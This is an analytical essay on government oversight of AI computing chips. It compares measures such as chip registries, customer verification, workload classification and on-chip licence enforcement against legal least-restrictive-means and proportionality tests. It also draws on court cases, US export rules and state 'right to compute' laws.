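# Least restrictive means in AI compute oversight: five measures compared

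## Compute oversight, its goals and the five measures

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. Compute oversight is governments' attempt to monitor or control those chips, to learn who is building powerful AI and sometimes to stop them. Governments already do a good deal of this. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

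### Chips, FLOP and the parties

An AI chip is a processor built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and an H100 can reach about 990 trillion. US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the peak multiply-accumulate rate, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the operation. The rate is doubled because each multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. For 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800.

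Developers use compute for training, the long computation in which a model learns from data, and for inference, running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but models produce so many answers that most AI compute goes to inference.

A firm that rents 5,000 H100s for three months to train a language model is the customer. Nvidia is the chip designer, and the company that bought the chips is the chip owner. The compute provider rents them out from its data centre. In the big clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the provider is also the owner. The regulator is the public body that enforces the rules, which for American chip exports is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

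A 90-day training run on 5,000 chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if training uses about 30 per cent of a chip's peak speed, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues assume in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The run would draw some 6.4 megawatts before networking and cooling, and renting the chips would cost about $60 million at the paper's 2023 cloud price of about $5.60 per chip-hour. Its compute would be just above the EU's threshold and a little over half of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that outside researchers estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The compute used to train notable models was doubling about every six months when the paper was written, so by late 2026 this would be a large run but probably far below the frontier.

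### Why governments look to compute

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone has published a method, anyone can copy it and nobody can withdraw it, whereas chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, name four properties of compute that follow from this difference or add to it.

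Compute is detectable because a large cluster is hard to conceal. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a building, a cooling system and a power contract to match. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can prevent others from using it, and quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Very few firms make the chips. Nvidia has had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre AI chip designs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A rule that binds a handful of companies can therefore cover nearly every advanced AI chip.

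Sastry and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the case for compute oversight. Some dangerous models may need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of our example, and researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Measures aimed at large clusters would not detect work on that scale. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for any given ability every year, and training spread over many small sites, if it becomes practical, would be harder to detect. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still take the most compute as long as scaling keeps improving them. That seems right, but it doesn't address the abilities of last year's best models, which take less and less compute to reproduce.

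Finding a data centre does not show what runs inside it. A regulator who wants to know more has to get information from the owner, the provider or the chip, and the five measures below are different ways of getting it.

### Five measures, applied to one firm

Usage data records who used how much compute, when and where. It does not include content, which is the customer's code, training data, models and outputs.

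A chip registry records which AI chips exist, who owns each one and where it is. In our example, it would list 5,000 serial numbers with the owner's name and a street address, but not the renting firm. Location verification adds a check that the chips are at that address. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would accept site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

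Customer verification, or know-your-customer (KYC), requires compute providers to establish who their customers are and who owns them. The provider would ask a customer firm for its registration papers, its headquarters and its ultimate parent company, and keep the answers on file. The duty does not cover what the firm trains.

Under aggregate usage reporting, the provider gives the regulator totals, such as how many chips it runs and perhaps how many chip-hours it sold. It doesn't name customers or describe individual jobs. Our firm's 10.8 million chip-hours would appear only as part of a total.

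Workload classification means inferring what kind of job is running from technical signals, without reading code or data. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives internet traffic as a simple signal. A cluster doing inference constantly exchanges traffic with its users, while a training cluster typically reads data held on site. A classifier might mark the firm's job as training and estimate its size without reading the training text or the model.

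On-chip enforcement builds the rule into the chip or its firmware, the low-level software that comes with the device, so that the chip blocks, limits or stops computation when someone breaks the rule. The 5,000 chips could be designed to start only with a valid digital licence, or to link up only in groups no larger than the licence allows. If the licence lapsed in week seven, the run could halt then. This is the only one of the five measures that acts directly on the firm's work, since the other four produce information about the firm and leave any action to people. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues called such mechanisms highly speculative, with feasibility and robustness unproven. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, nevertheless plans a stricter bill for 2027, according to Infobae. It would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before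 connecting. The Chip Security Act itself would show where chips are but could not switch them off.

### Six goals

An oversight goal must be specific enough that people can tell when a measure has failed to meet it, so "make AI safer" is too vague. Six specific goals cover most of what governments and researchers want from compute oversight.

1. Keep chips out of barred places. The worry is diversion, the movement of export-controlled chips to a place or owner not allowed to have them. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Act is the legislative answer. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed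 to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass.

2. Keep barred customers from renting compute. A company that cannot import chips may still rent them in a third country.

3. Know how much compute exists and where. This is the most modest of the six, since a total is enough. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relates. Ignorance has costs of its own: Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when wrong estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure for an American build-up.

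4. Detect large undeclared training runs. A developer can hide a run on chips the regulator knows about, or use chips the regulator has never heard of, and the two call for different remedies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a cluster's network traffic and so yields evidence of how known chips are used. The paper leaves the prevention of undeclared compute entirely to other work.

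5. Trace harmful use of rented compute. Here the harm has already happened, and the task is to get from the damage to the customer behind it, and to shut the offending system down. Sastry and colleagues compare this with websites that sell illegal drugs: the sellers often stay anonymous, but the company hosting the site can take it offline.

6. Hold rival states to agreed limits. The party under oversight is now a government, with the motive and the means to cheat and with military secrets to protect. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, discuss a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would track chips and check what developers say they use them for. They also count the years the original took. Seven passed between the first American plans for international control of nuclear material and President Eisenhower's "Atoms for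 Peace" speech, then three more to negotiate the agency's statute and another before it came into force.

The law on the second goal has just changed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes "remote access" as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without ever receiving the hardware. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity this way fell outside its export regulations. BIS (2026) describes a new rule as a way to stop such arrangements from circumventing the limits on physical shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

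Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to or for a company headquartered in China or another listed country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s. Our firm's 5,000 H100s provide some 79 million TPP, more than six times the threshold, so whether their supplier needs a licence depends on who owns the firm, which a registry entry for the chips would not settle.

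The goals require very different amounts of information. A government needs customers' names to trace a harmful job to the person who ran it, but not to learn how much compute its territory holds. A measure that is excessive for one goal may therefore be insufficient for another, so a general verdict on "KYC" or "chip tracking" is of little use.

### Whose interests are at stake

Firms worry first about trade secrets. AI developers increasingly keep even the amount of compute behind a model confidential, since a competitor could use it to work out what a copy would cost, and cloud providers say little about where their data centres are and how much compute they hold. A regulator that collects this information from all of them holds a file that spies and competitors would want to read. Sastry and colleagues concede that mandatory reporting could thereby spread the capabilities it is meant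 to contain.

People whose personal data is processed have separate interests, because they are usually not the customer. When a hospital trains a model on patient records, for example, the patients have no say in who monitors the cluster. Oversight also affects researchers, since most computing requires no permission. Having to identify themselves or wait for approval changes which experiments they attempt, more so at a university than at a company with a compliance department.

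On-chip measures also affect the owner's control of the hardware. Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to resist on-chip checks even where the checks reveal nothing private, and they point to Apple's fight with the FBI in 2016 over a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid a private party to break into the phone before a court could hear the dispute, so whether the government can compel such access remained unsettled. An off switch also creates a security risk, because someone could steal the key and use it. Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that location features would likewise give attackers a new way in, and would burden lawful companies while smugglers carry on through shell firms. His opinion piece offers no measurements, but the burden on lawful owners is real even if tracking works.

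### The early case for narrow tailoring

Sastry and colleagues propose compute oversight and, in the last part of their paper, five safeguards to limit it. First, they would exclude small-scale and non-AI computing. This would exempt nearly all chips, since they estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a high-end data-centre AI chip. Second, they would build privacy-preserving methods into oversight of the rest. Third, they would reserve controls that apply in advance for harms so large that no one could pay for them afterwards. Fourth, they want regulators to review thresholds and methods at least once a year. Fifth, they want legal safeguards, in statute where possible, such as limits on what a regulator may request, judicial review and protection for whistleblowers.

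The second safeguard bears most directly on the choice of measure. Sastry and colleagues ask governments to tailor measures narrowly, to get much of the available risk reduction "with minimal intrusion on privacy". Their example is KYC that covers only direct buyers of large amounts of cloud compute, which would have almost no effect on ordinary consumers' privacy. They also hope for hardware and software that could send a regulator only a single bit, compliant or not, though this was a research aim in 2024.

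People who agree on the principle can still differ widely over what counts as narrow. Bernabei and colleagues want on-chip firmware to gather only limited information, such as whether a training run has crossed a compute threshold, or snapshots of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The threshold check reveals close to a single bit of information, but the weights are the developer's most valuable secret.

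Sastry and colleagues present their safeguards as heuristics, and they are sensible ones. But the safeguards do not settle how to choose between a registry and a licence check when both might work, or how much doubt about whether the milder measure would work is enough to justify the harsher one. Courts face that kind of choice whenever a law burdens a right, and many ask whether a less restrictive means would have achieved the same end.

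## How the least-restrictive-means test works

Courts in Germany, Canada, Britain and many other countries ask whether a less restrictive means is available as one step in a longer inquiry called proportionality. American courts ask this mainly under strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard for reviewing laws. A ministry can also ask it before drafting a rule. For compute oversight, that may be more useful, since a rule can be in force for years before a judge hears a case about it.

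### The steps, with an invented example

Suppose a government wants to catch large training runs that developers have not declared, and its advisers propose three measures. They score how intrusive each measure is, with higher scores for heavier burdens, and estimate its effectiveness as the share of undeclared runs it would catch. These measures are invented, and real ones seldom come with such clear figures.

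| Measure | Intrusion | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 80% |
| C | 5 | 85% |

The government prefers C. The test then runs as follows.

1. State the aim. The government says it needs to catch at least 75 per cent of undeclared runs.
2. Check that the measure serves the aim. C catches runs, so it passes. Few measures fail here, because even a modest contribution is enough.
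3. List the available alternatives. These are A and B. An alternative has to be something the government could actually do, so a monitoring device that nobody has built yet does not count.
4. Remove the inadequate ones. A catches 60 per cent of runs, which is below the bar.
5. Choose the least burdensome of the rest. B and C both clear 75 per cent and B intrudes less, so B wins and C fails the test.
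6. Weigh what remains. B is the mildest way to reach the aim, but the aim may not be worth even B's intrusion. If undeclared runs turned out to do little harm, a court could reject B as well.

Steps 4 and 5 select the least intrusive measure whose effectiveness is at least some threshold T. If T is 60 per cent or lower, that measure is A. Between 60 and 80 per cent it is B, and between 80 and 85 per cent it is C. Above 85 per cent no measure qualifies, and the government has to lower the threshold, combine measures or devise a better one.

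### Necessity as Pareto efficiency

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy gave the best-known theoretical account of these steps in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights*, published in German in 1985. He treats rights as principles that a state must realise as far as the facts and competing principles allow. He describes necessity, the part of the test that compares alternatives, as a form of Pareto efficiency. A situation is Pareto efficient when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If a second measure serves the state's aim at least as well as the first and burdens the right less, the first restricts liberty needlessly, because switching would help the holder of the right without setting back the state's aim.

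Measure X, with effectiveness e(X) and intrusion i(X), is unnecessary if some available measure Y has e(Y) ≥ e(X) and i(Y) < i(X). If the example also included a measure D, with an intrusion of 4 and an effectiveness of 78 per cent, D would be unnecessary because B catches more runs and intrudes less. This holds whatever level of protection the government wants and however much privacy a caught run is worth.

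The same rule doesn't settle the choice between A, B and C, because the more effective measures are also more intrusive. Alexy leaves that choice to the final weighing. Under his "law of balancing", the more a measure interferes with one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He later turned this into a formula. The interference and the importance of the aim are each scored 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious), and each score is multiplied by the reliability of the evidence behind it, which is 1, ½ or ¼. If the two principles matter equally in the abstract, the right prevails when the product for the interference is larger than the product for the aim.

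The formula can also compare C with B. If C's extra intrusion is moderate and certain (2 × 1), and its five extra percentage points are a light gain that is merely plausible (1 × ½), the quotient is 4 and B is the better choice. The scores are judgements, so the arithmetic can't settle disagreements about them. But it does give doubtful benefits less weight, which matters for oversight measures that nobody has tried at scale. Comparing C with B also matters because a judge who weighed C only against doing nothing would see that it catches 85 per cent of undeclared runs, and might well approve it.

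### How effective must the alternative be?

B beat C in the example because the government asked for 75 per cent. If it had insisted on the highest attainable protection, only C would have passed, even though the measures were the same. The main dispute about the test is how much freedom the government has to choose the level of protection.

German constitutional law accepts an alternative only if it is equally effective. The democratic argument for this strict reading is that voters elect a parliament to decide how much risk the country should run, and a judge who replaces C with B cuts the level of protection from 85 to 80 per cent without that mandate. The strict reading also keeps necessity a question of fact and leaves value judgements until the end. Its weakness is that real alternatives almost never match in every respect. The milder measure usually catches a little less, costs a little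 more or takes longer to set up, so a competent government lawyer can nearly always find a difference, and the necessity step removes only badly designed laws like D.

If the test required the mildest measure that helps at all, hardly any law could pass it, because a milder measure that still helped a little would rule out each one.

Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, looks for a position between these two. On his moderate reading, a court first identifies the alternatives that would achieve the aim in a real and substantial way. It then compares their effects on rights and asks whether the government's measure is still preferable overall, given the benefits and drawbacks of each option. B would stay in the comparison even if the government wanted 85 per cent, because catching four runs in five still achieves the aim substantially. The drawback of this reading is that some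 of the weighing happens earlier, in the necessity step, so a court can no longer present that step as purely factual.

The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The Treasury had barred the British financial sector from dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear weapons programme. The bank had served two entities involved in the nuclear and missile programmes, but the trial judge found that it had done so unknowingly, despite conscientious checks (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013). Lord Reed set out four questions, which *An ABC on proportionality* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013) traces to the Canadian case *R v Oakes* (1986). The third is whether a less intrusive measure was available "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective".

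Lord Reed dissented on the outcome, but Lord Sumption, for the majority, agreed with him on this point. Lord Sumption thought the argument over equal effectiveness sterile in ordinary cases, because effectiveness and intrusion are both matters of degree and one usually rises with the other. That seems right, though the result now depends mostly on what counts as "unacceptably". Giving up C's extra five points is easy to accept if a missed run is a paperwork offence, but much harder if the run could produce a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

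### Goals written to fit a measure

If the wording of the goal can decide the result, a government has a reason to write its preferred measure into the goal. For example, the first of the six oversight goals is to keep chips out of barred places. A ministry that wanted tracking hardware could restate this as "to confirm by a signal from each chip that it remains at its licensed address", which only one kind of measure can achieve. If the stated goal is instead to find most diverted chips within a month, then inspections, sales records and signals can all be candidates.

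The US Supreme Court rejected a circular definition of the state's interest in *Simon & Schuster v New York State Crime Victims Board* (1991). New York required publishers to hand over what they owed to criminals who wrote about their crimes, so that victims could claim the money. The state board defended the law by citing an interest in compensating victims specifically from the proceeds of such storytelling. The Court said the board had taken the effect of the statute and called it the state's interest, a circular argument that "makes all statutes look narrowly tailored". The state's real interest was in compensating victims from criminals' assets, which gave it no reason to single out books.

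Canada's Supreme Court gave a similar warning in *Alberta v Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), and the case also shows how hard that warning is to follow. Alberta had begun requiring a photograph on every driving licence, and a religious community that objects to photographs asked for an exemption. Chief Justice McLachlin wrote that courts should not accept a goal defined so exactly that no alternative could meet it. But her majority upheld the rule, four to three. It took the goal to be minimising identity theft through a complete photo database of licence holders, which any exemption would leave incomplete. The exemption would have added a few hundred people to the more than 700,000 Albertans who, as Justice Abella pointed out in dissent, were already missing from the database because they had no licence.

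Abella's argument suggests checking a government's stated goal against the gaps it tolerates elsewhere. If a government claims to need the location of every chip but exempts those sold before a certain date, it does not really need them all. The same check helped to decide *Bank Mellat*, in which the court ruled for the bank by five votes to four. Insure Reinsure's *UK direction against major Iranian bank Bank Mellat ruled unlawful* (2013) explains that the particular problem was the Treasury's failure to justify singling out the bank.

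### Who has to prove it

With a new technology, the burden of proof can decide the case on its own. The example has so far treated B's 80 per cent as known, but suppose the advisers can say only that B would catch between 65 and 90 per cent of undeclared runs, with the bar still at 75. If the government has to prove that B falls short, it will fail, and C is unlawful. If C's challengers have to prove that B is good enough, they will fail, and C stands.

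In *Ashcroft v ACLU* (2004) the US Supreme Court put that burden on the government. Congress had made it a crime to publish material harmful to minors on the web for commercial purposes, with a defence for sites that checked age, for example by asking for a credit card. The challengers proposed filtering software on home computers as a milder alternative. The court voted five to four to keep the law on hold because the government had not shown that filters would be less effective. Filters might work better, since they also block foreign sites that American prosecutors can't reach. So the American test formally requires the alternative to be equally effective, as the German one does, but the government loses when the evidence is unclear.

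Justice Breyer objected in dissent that filters were already on sale and therefore part of the status quo, so the Court should have asked how much the law would add to them. His point also applies to compute, where export licences and sanctions lists already exist. A new measure and its less restrictive alternatives should each get credit only for what they catch beyond those existing controls.

*McCullen v Coakley* (2014) concerned what a government must do before it adopts a more restrictive measure. Massachusetts had banned people from standing within 35 feet of the entrance to an abortion clinic. The law applied regardless of what anyone said, so the court used intermediate scrutiny, which does not require the least restrictive means. The court still unanimously struck the law down. The state had to show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, and it was not enough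 that a fixed zone was easier to police. Massachusetts already had laws against obstructing clinic entrances but could not cite any prosecutions under them in 17 years. The nearest equivalent in compute oversight would be a government that demands control over chips when it has never inspected the addresses on its existing export licences.

*Free Speech Coalition v Paxton* (2025) makes the test harder to rely on. Texas required websites to verify that visitors were adults, for instance from a government ID, if more than a third of the site's material was sexual and harmful to minors. The court held, by six votes to three, that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally, and it applied intermediate scrutiny. Texas therefore did not have to show that no less restrictive method would protect children. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny, though she accepted that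 the law might pass it.

*Paxton* is the closest of these cases to customer verification, because it concerns a duty to identify people before they get access to something lawful. A court could treat a federal identity check for renting chips the same way. It could also decide that renting chips is not speech. The check would then be ordinary economic regulation, which American courts uphold if it has any rational basis. So federal compute rules may never face a least-restrictive-means test in court, though the test can still be useful to the people who write them.

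### A strict standard for compute itself

Some state legislators want to close that gap by statute. Montana's governor signed the first "right to compute" law on 16 April 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025). That law, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires government actions that restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and networks, so the Act covers laptops as well as data centres.

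The Act puts the least-restrictive-means test in its definition of a compelling interest, which must be one that "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means". This is odd drafting, since it makes the importance of an aim depend on the tools available to reach it. The Act names four compelling interests: risk policies for AI-controlled critical infrastructure, action against fraud, protection from harmful deepfakes and the abatement of nuisances from data centres. The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't mention undeclared training runs or dangerous capabilities, so a state that wanted to police those would have to argue that doing so is a compelling interest.

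The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for state legislators to copy, has published a model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*, that repeats Montana's standard almost word for word. It omits the one duty Montana placed on users of AI, which is to have a risk management policy for critical infrastructure. That duty is mild. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* says Montana's law requires a shutdown mechanism, but the enacted text does not.

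Three states took up similar bills in 2026, and none had become law by that summer.

- New Hampshire's HB 1124 went furthest. A House committee backed it 15 to 0 and the House passed it by voice vote on 11 March, as FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute* records. The bill then went to interim study after reaching the Senate, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as not having become law.
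- Ohio's HB 392 came out of committee in amended form on 10 June, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. In August Ohio House's *House Bill 392* still showed no vote by the full House.
- South Carolina's H. 4657 follows Montana's wording closely. South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) shows it going to a House committee on 13 January, and LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* listed nothing later in June.

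Small differences in wording would change what these laws require. In the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, a compelling interest is one that "cannot be achieved without burdening the lawful use of computational resources". Under that wording, the government would have to show that some burden is unavoidable, which is easier than showing that no lighter burden would work. Ohio would still require narrow tailoring, but a court could read that phrase as loosely as the *McCullen* court did.

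Montana's Act applies only if a measure restricts the "common or intended use" of computing. A state duty to report total capacity leaves every job running, so the state could argue that the Act does not apply. It could say the same of a chip registry that merely records owners. But if owners had to register before they could switch their chips on, registration would be a condition or a permit, and the Act lists both. Customer verification always imposes such a condition, because a firm that will not name its parent company cannot rent. The state would need evidence that no milder measure, such as reporting totals, would serve its purpose. For workload classification, the answer depends on the design. A provider that reads signals it already collects restricts nobody, but a rule that made customers change how they run their jobs would need the same justification as customer verification.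 On-chip enforcement is a restriction because it can stop a lawful owner's computation, so the state would have to show that each available milder measure fails.

New Hampshire's bill would have gone further by also forbidding government to infringe "rights to property, free expression, or privacy regarding such resources" without the same justification, according to the text published in New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026)*. Courts could then apply the strict standard to registries, customer files and classifiers merely because of the information they collect. Totals that name no customer would be the easiest to defend.

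Supporters of the test have compute oversight in mind. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* objects to rules triggered by compute thresholds and to agencies deciding who may use computing power. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, told New Hampshire legislators that the standard is strict scrutiny but still lets a state act against fraud and harmful deepfakes.

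Critics doubt that much oversight would survive the test. *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* (ohjeez, 2026) quotes a commentator named Wilcox, who says that most oversight "can't clear that bar" and expects challenges to safety testing, bias audits and transparency rules. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports the worry that large companies will benefit most, because states and cities would find their projects harder to regulate. Litigation may also delay a rule for years, even if the rule would eventually pass the test.

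These laws are also weaker than their name suggests. An ordinary statute cannot stop a later legislature from passing a conflicting one, and a legislature can always declare in a new law that its own restriction is necessary. The protection therefore works mainly against agencies and local governments, and Ohio's bill expressly excludes the General Assembly from its definition of a state agency. A constitutional amendment, which some New Hampshire legislators have proposed, would bind the legislature too. Neither a state statute nor a state amendment limits the federal government. Montana's Act covers only state and local bodies and disclaims any effect on federal law, so it does not apply to the export rules or the Chip Security Act.

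## How intrusion and risk reduction are measured

Applying the least-restrictive-means test to a measure requires an estimate of how effective it would be, usually before anyone has tried it at scale. Intrusion is even harder to estimate because it covers several different burdens. A firm may not mind a regulator knowing the address of its data centre, but mind very much that the regulator could switch the data centre off.

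### Seven dimensions of intrusion

An intrusion profile lists these burdens separately, with a rating for the measure on each of seven dimensions. Each dimension has anchors for low, middle and high, and a measure can also fall between two anchors.

| Dimension | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the measure reveals | Where chips are, or totals that name no customer | Who a customer is and how much compute it used | Content: code, training data, models or outputs |
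| How many uninvolved parties it covers | Few, because it applies only to very large users | Everyone who rents AI chips | People who use ordinary computers and cloud services |
| How fine and continuous the record is | One entry, with yearly updates | One record per month or per job | A log by the minute or second |
| Who holds the record | The company that already has the information | One regulator | Several agencies or governments |
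| How easily others can reuse it | Hard: the record answers one question and soon expires | Possible, with new legal permission | Easy: a searchable file, open to other purposes |
| What security weakness it adds | None beyond ordinary business records | A central file worth stealing | A backdoor or remote switch that works on many machines |
| Whether it can stop lawful activity | No | It can delay or refuse access until the customer supplies documents | It can halt a job that is already running |

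The first row ranks five kinds of information: location, identity, quantity, activity and content. For the firm that rents 5,000 H100s, these are the data centre's street address, the firm's name and parent company, its 10.8 million chip-hours, its 90 days of training a model, and the training text and the model itself. Activity falls between the middle and high anchors. A total for the whole data centre is a quantity, but it rates low because nobody can work out the firm's share from it unless the firm is the only customer.

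Uninvolved parties matter because most customers under a broad rule have done nothing of interest to the regulator. A threshold can exempt most of them. For example, a rule for customers renting more than 750 H100s would cover our firm but not a student with one chip. Detail matters because frequent records together reveal more about a firm's work. A yearly entry shows that the firm rents 5,000 chips, while a minute-by-minute log also shows when the run crashed and when the engineers restarted it, which would be useful to a competitor.

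Bernabei and colleagues ask who would do the verifying and how they would keep the information secure, but leave both questions to policymakers. Each additional organisation that holds the information has staff who can leak it and systems that can be hacked. A separate danger is that an organisation holding the information lawfully will use it for another purpose. Bernabei and colleagues imagine, for example, the FBI using a compute law to claim access to the on-chip mechanism that keeps unauthorised applications off iPhones. The FBI would then log what it collects in a national database of chip use, access and location.

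The last two dimensions cover harm that can happen even if nobody reads a record, such as someone stealing the key to a remote switch or an official using the switch on the wrong customer.

### Usage data and content in American law

The order in the first row follows distinctions that judges already draw when the state asks a communications company about its customers. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, applies the American version of these distinctions to compute. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and the government conducts a search when it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the numbers a person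 dials, which the phone company records for its own business, but distinguished those numbers from the conversation.

Lu compares a compute provider's records of purchases and usage to the numbers dialled on a phone. The provider already keeps these records for routine business, so the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect them. Encrypted content is more like the phone conversation itself. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys and sell confidential computing, which hides data from the provider even while a chip processes it. A customer who turns on these features has deliberately shut the provider out, much like someone who locks a briefcase.

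Lu also relies on *Carpenter v United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court protected the location records that phone companies collect from mobile phones. The Court stressed how revealing the records are and that people need a phone to take part in modern life. But under *Carpenter*, the legal status of usage data is less certain than Lu suggests. Like usage data, the location records were not content. They were business data held by a third party, and the Court protected them because of their depth and reach. *Smith* still seems to cover a total of chip-hours, but it may not cover a year of minute-by-minute logs about a named customer.

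As Lu acknowledges, courts have decided very little of this, and they have not settled whether customers can reasonably expect privacy in encrypted cloud data. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create such an expectation, because it resembles translating a text, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. Lu agrees with commentators who reply that an outsider can learn a language but cannot guess an encryption key.

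It is also unclear how far terms of service can weaken users' privacy protection. In *United States v Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an internet provider's contractual right to look at emails did not end the customers' privacy in them. But in *United States v Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California found that a user who accepted Microsoft's terms had consented to a search of his files. If other courts follow *Bohannon*, providers could remove much of the protection by rewriting their contracts.

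The Fourth Amendment binds the government and those acting for it, so a provider that inspects jobs for its own reasons does not breach it. In *United States v Miller* (2020) the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files for images of child abuse, because the law required it to report such images but not to search for them. By the same reasoning, a duty to report training runs that a provider knows about is less likely to make it a government agent than a duty to look for them. But if software flags a run and no employee checks it, an official who opens the underlying data may learn more than the provider knew, and appeals courts disagree about whether that requires a warrant.

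The First Amendment limits what the government can make a provider say. Under a test from *Zauderer* (1985), the government may compel commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu expects this test to allow a requirement to report that a run used a certain number of chips for a certain number of days. A court might be much stricter about a requirement to report whether a customer's model could assist cyberattacks, because the provider would have to make a judgement, often about a model it cannot inspect. BIS proposed a duty of this kind in January 2024, for training runs by foreign customers.

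Lu's boldest claim is that an order to write decryption tools would be compelled speech. Some courts have treated encryption source code as expressive, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Junger v Daley* (2000), but many distinguish expressive code from code that merely performs a function. Lu argues that a cloud provider's encryption is both expressive and functional, since it carries out a public promise of privacy that a backdoor would force the provider to break. This seems stretched, because almost any order to change a product could then become a dispute about speech. Lu argues more convincingly that a general backdoor is too broad, because it would expose every customer to find a few who could encrypt their data themselves.

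### Identity, IP addresses and traffic data in EU law

The EU's Court of Justice grades an interference by what officials could learn about someone's private life. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police investigating the theft of a wallet and a mobile phone asked for the identities of people whose numbers had been active on the stolen phone over 12 days, according to the Court's *Criminal offences that are not particularly serious may justify access* (2018). The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that these data would not allow "precise conclusions" about private lives. The interference was therefore not serious, and the investigation of an ordinary crime could justify it. Access to the date, time, duration and recipients of communications, or to people's locations, is a serious interference, as the digital rights network EDRi points out.

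The Court of Justice of the European Union has changed its position on IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed states to make providers retain the civil identity of all users to fight crime, as the law journal eucrim reports. At the time, it regarded the retention of IP addresses as a serious interference, according to a statement in *Top EU Court Says There's No Right To Online Anonymity* by the French digital rights association that gave the case its name. In a 2024 case of the same name, the court held that states may, on certain conditions, require general retention of IP addresses to fight any crime, as it announced in *Combating criminal offences and interference with fundamental rights* (2024).

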